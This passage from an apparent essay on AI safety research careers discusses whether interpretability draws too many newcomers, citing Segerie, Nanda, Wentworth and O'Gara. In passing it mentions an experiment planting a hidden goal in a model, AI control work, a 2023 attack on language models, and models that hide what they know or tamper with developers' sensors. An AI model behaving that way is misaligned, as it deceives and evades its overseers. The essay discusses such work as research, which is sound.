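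Dan Hendrycks, that agenda's lead author, had published benchmarks that test image classifiers on pictures with noise, blur and other ordinary damage. He went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. His prizes and competitions were meant to influence other machine learning researchers. His publications don't show whether robustness research made him worried about AI risk, or whether he chose it because he already was.

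The field's influence on these careers is also hard to separate from the funder's. The speakers at a 2021 workshop on machine learning security included Mądry, Kolter, David Wagner, Aditi Raghunathan and Olsson, whose employer funded the other four. Someone who changed their mind at such an event might credit a colleague, a grant or the subject itself.

These five people are easy to find because they reached important positions in AI safety, so they are not a representative sample of the field. A robustness researcher who went on to improve advertising software or medical scans would not appear on such a list, and there may be hundreds of these researchers for every one like Carlini. A fairly easy improvement would be to draw 200 authors at random from robustness papers published in 2018, do the same for interpretability, and look up what they work on now. This would show whether their later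 work is relevant to AI safety, but only interviews could show why they chose it.

Careers out of interpretability have the same limits, but a few show a different kind of movement, in which people gain skills and contacts in the field and then move to another part of AI safety. A safety grant paid for Sam Marks's postdoctoral job at Northeastern University, and he later led the experiment with a planted hidden goal at Anthropic. Cody Rushing trained in interpretability and now works on AI control, which tries to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned.

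### Did interpretability attract too many people?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety in France, thought that too few people were making that second move. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he argued that far too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work. He gave these examples:

- At the end of ARENA in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability.
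- Apart Research, which runs weekend research competitions, drew 3.12 times as many participants to its interpretability events as to the others.
- At the end of the last three ML4Good training camps, where he taught, all the students were initially interested in interpretability.
- Interpretability was among the most competitive subjects at MATS. Applicants worked hard, were rejected and lost motivation.

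Segerie included himself in the criticism. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to use it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". He then sent too many students the same way.

He accepted that interpretability is an excellent way to recruit technical people, and compared it to a honeypot, but he thought most recruits would do more good elsewhere after joining the field. He suggested technical work that helps governments regulate AI, tests for dangerous abilities, public explanation and adversarial robustness. He admired the 2023 attack on language models by Kolter and his colleagues, which worked without any analysis of what happened inside the models. He thought the safety community would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing by studying a model's internals.

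Segerie's figures are good evidence that interpretability attracted beginners, but weaker evidence about careers. The ARENA organiser replied that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to turn participants into safety researchers, and that the original plan hadn't even been to push for safety topics. The organiser added that participants had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers, so many naturally picked similar topics. On this account, the 14 out of 16 figure mostly reflects that exposure.

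Another reader thought interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could productively work on, and that it would be useful as a supply of puzzles even if the results weren't. This defends interpretability as training, which Segerie could accept as long as people eventually moved on. He was also less sure that the field had too many senior researchers.

His numbers are from 2023 and shouldn't be taken as a description of 2026. He later welcomed the broader courses at ARENA, MATS and ML4Good, and he became more optimistic about interpretability. He still taught it early in his seminars, because even a rough introduction to it engaged students more than his carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions. He compared the two directly, but this is one teacher's experience, and he didn't report which was better at changing minds.

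Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and has supervised about 50 people through MATS, made a milder version of the complaint in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, hosted by Wiblin. He expected interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other safety research, partly because it is a "nerd snipe", a problem technical people find hard to leave alone, and partly because it has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. In the summary published with the interview, the wording is blunter ("probably too popular"), and low computing costs are also mentioned.

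Nanda was also concerned that people trying to make AI safe discussed adversarial robustness too little. The subject has thousands of published papers, but a field that large can still have few people working on the part that matters for catastrophic risk.

He had little to gain from telling people to go elsewhere, since he was recruiting for his own programme at the time. His advice to choose a more neglected area was for people with no strong preference. He wanted many more people in AI safety overall, including in interpretability, and thought that advice about neglected areas often treats researchers as more interchangeable than they are. He is motivated by quick results and finds the problems in interpretability beautiful, and he thought he would be much less effective in another area.

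Wiblin doubted that many 20-year-olds are much better suited to one branch of safety research than another. Nanda admitted he had no trial data. He thought the difference in suitability was large among the very best researchers, and recommended that newcomers try several areas and apply widely.

Nanda also pointed out that more applicants don't automatically produce more researchers, because experienced people can only supervise and hire so many. "Oversubscribed" may therefore describe the number of applicants more than the number of working researchers. Too many applicants for a fixed number of places would still waste some people's time, as Segerie complained, but it wouldn't take many researchers away from other subjects.

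The field may be popular for no deep reason. In a discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy*, one commenter wrote that before a line of research has produced clear results, a company's decision to invest in it depends largely on chance, including what appeals to the research leaders and whether good researchers happen to be excited about the topic and free to work on it.

### Why newcomers may drift towards easy problems

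John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a broader complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), without singling out interpretability. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He took it as given that most of the field works on the wrong problems, linked to other people's arguments for this, and focused on explaining how it could have happened.

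Much of his explanation is another form of selection, which acts on who stays rather than on who joins. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a project:

1. Alice tries to find a way to get a model to reveal what it knows, even when it has reason to hide it. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises that she is making no progress, and switches to technical work on AI governance.
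2. Bob works on getting AI systems to debate one another so that people can judge their answers. He produces some modest results and feels that he is getting somewhere.
3. Funders can see Bob's results, but nobody can easily measure how much they help humanity to survive. Bob gets more money and continues.

When many people do this, a field fills with problems where progress is easy to show, whether or not they are the important ones. Wentworth notes that the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

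He thinks individuals also avoid hard problems without noticing. A third newcomer, Carol, considers how to train a system if it can tamper with the sensors its developers rely on. She sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier within seconds. She can then tell herself the easier version is a useful first step, and her friends in the field will probably agree.

Wentworth blames recruitment. He says university clubs associated with effective altruism have been the main way into alignment work and mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He believes the central problems require roughly the skill of someone with a physics doctorate and some research experience. He would recruit such people and keep them somewhat separate from the existing field.

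His mechanism fits image robustness research well, where small gains in robust accuracy were much easier to show than progress against realistic attackers. It also fits the small circuits that interpretability beginners like to study. A funder that rewards only visible output would lose Alice in either field.

But Alice's story is less discouraging than Wentworth suggests. She learned something important about alignment and moved to governance, one of the alternatives Segerie recommended to interpretability researchers. She would count as a success for AI safety as a whole, even though technical alignment lost her. Wentworth also bases the claim about physicists largely on personal encounters, including at a conference for people already working on theoretical problems. Physicists who had tried alignment and given up wouldn't have been there.

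### Replies to the complaints

Segerie asked in a post how each use of interpretability would reduce the danger from AI, and rejected most of the answers. In the comments, an alignment researcher strongly disagreed with this general approach, which they thought was the wrong way to judge new science. They argued that nobody could have listed the useful applications of electricity before understanding what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. They thought people should look for deep problems with surprising phenomena and quick feedback from experiments, and that interpretability has both. It also looked to them like the best chance of understanding in a principled way how deep learning works.

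Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research. Someone still has to compare the likely benefits and difficulties of different directions. A second critic said that if the aim is a general theory of deep learning, people should work on that theory directly and use interpretability to find out where it fails.

Given Segerie's figures, even the researcher who defended interpretability thought junior researchers were probably doing too much of it, but the two disagreed about why. The defender believed that people chose interpretability mainly because nothing else looked promising to them, and that the best remedy was to write convincing explanations of the alternatives. If that is right, criticizing interpretability without explaining the alternatives won't lead many people to work on something else.

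In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic of the field argued that research should preferably either show growing success at some useful task or come with a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. The sceptic added that it can be worth spending some resources on very speculative projects that have neither, and thought Segerie hadn't said this clearly enough. Nobody in these discussions uses numbers to settle how much to spend on such projects.

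People can also change what they work on without leaving interpretability, as Nanda's team did when it gave up on complete reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he said the team looks for important problems that interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to work on. Work chosen this way may bear little resemblance to the circuits research that drew the team's members to the field.

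In *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), Aidan O'Gara argued for a larger role for robustness because models that resist attacks could stop people from using AI to cause a catastrophe. A critic doubted that working on robustness was the best choice for many altruistic researchers. The critic argued that large-scale hacking or propaganda would take so many requests to an AI company's models that society would probably notice and restrict access in time, and that developers could leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

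O'Gara replied that he hadn't called robustness the best choice for any particular person. He expected AI safety to grow to perhaps 10,000 people by the end of the decade, and worried that its few favourite subjects, mainly interpretability and the supervision of very capable models, couldn't absorb them all. In a field of that size, a subject that a team of a dozen should ignore might still deserve a place. He suggested that robustness make up no more than 5% or 10% of research by safety-focused people. The critic agreed with nearly all of his reply.

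His forecast of 10,000 now looks rather high. The forum headcount, which includes non-technical work, rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. That is about 40% a year, though some of the growth reflects a longer list of organisations. At that rate the field would reach 10,000 around 2032. The point about room to grow is still sound even if the forecast is a few years early, and it fits Nanda's remark that only so many people can supervise newcomers. A field with many established professors, such as robustness, can train more students than one with a few overworked mentors.

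O'Gara and Wentworth disagree about what AI safety is short of. If progress on alignment depends on a few exceptionally hard ideas, thousands of extra people may not help, and may even reward easy work by praising each other's results. If safety also requires a lot of ordinary testing, attacking and repairing of models, most of those people could be useful. The second view seems more plausible for misuse of existing models, because a competent attacker can find a weakness without a new theory of alignment.

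O'Gara also hoped that robustness research by people concerned about safety would bring others to the subject and point them towards more useful parts of it. In the invented example, this could matter more than the 100 people whom field A persuaded, because the other 4,900 could also switch from studying small changes to images to studying attacks on language models, even if they weren't worried about catastrophe.
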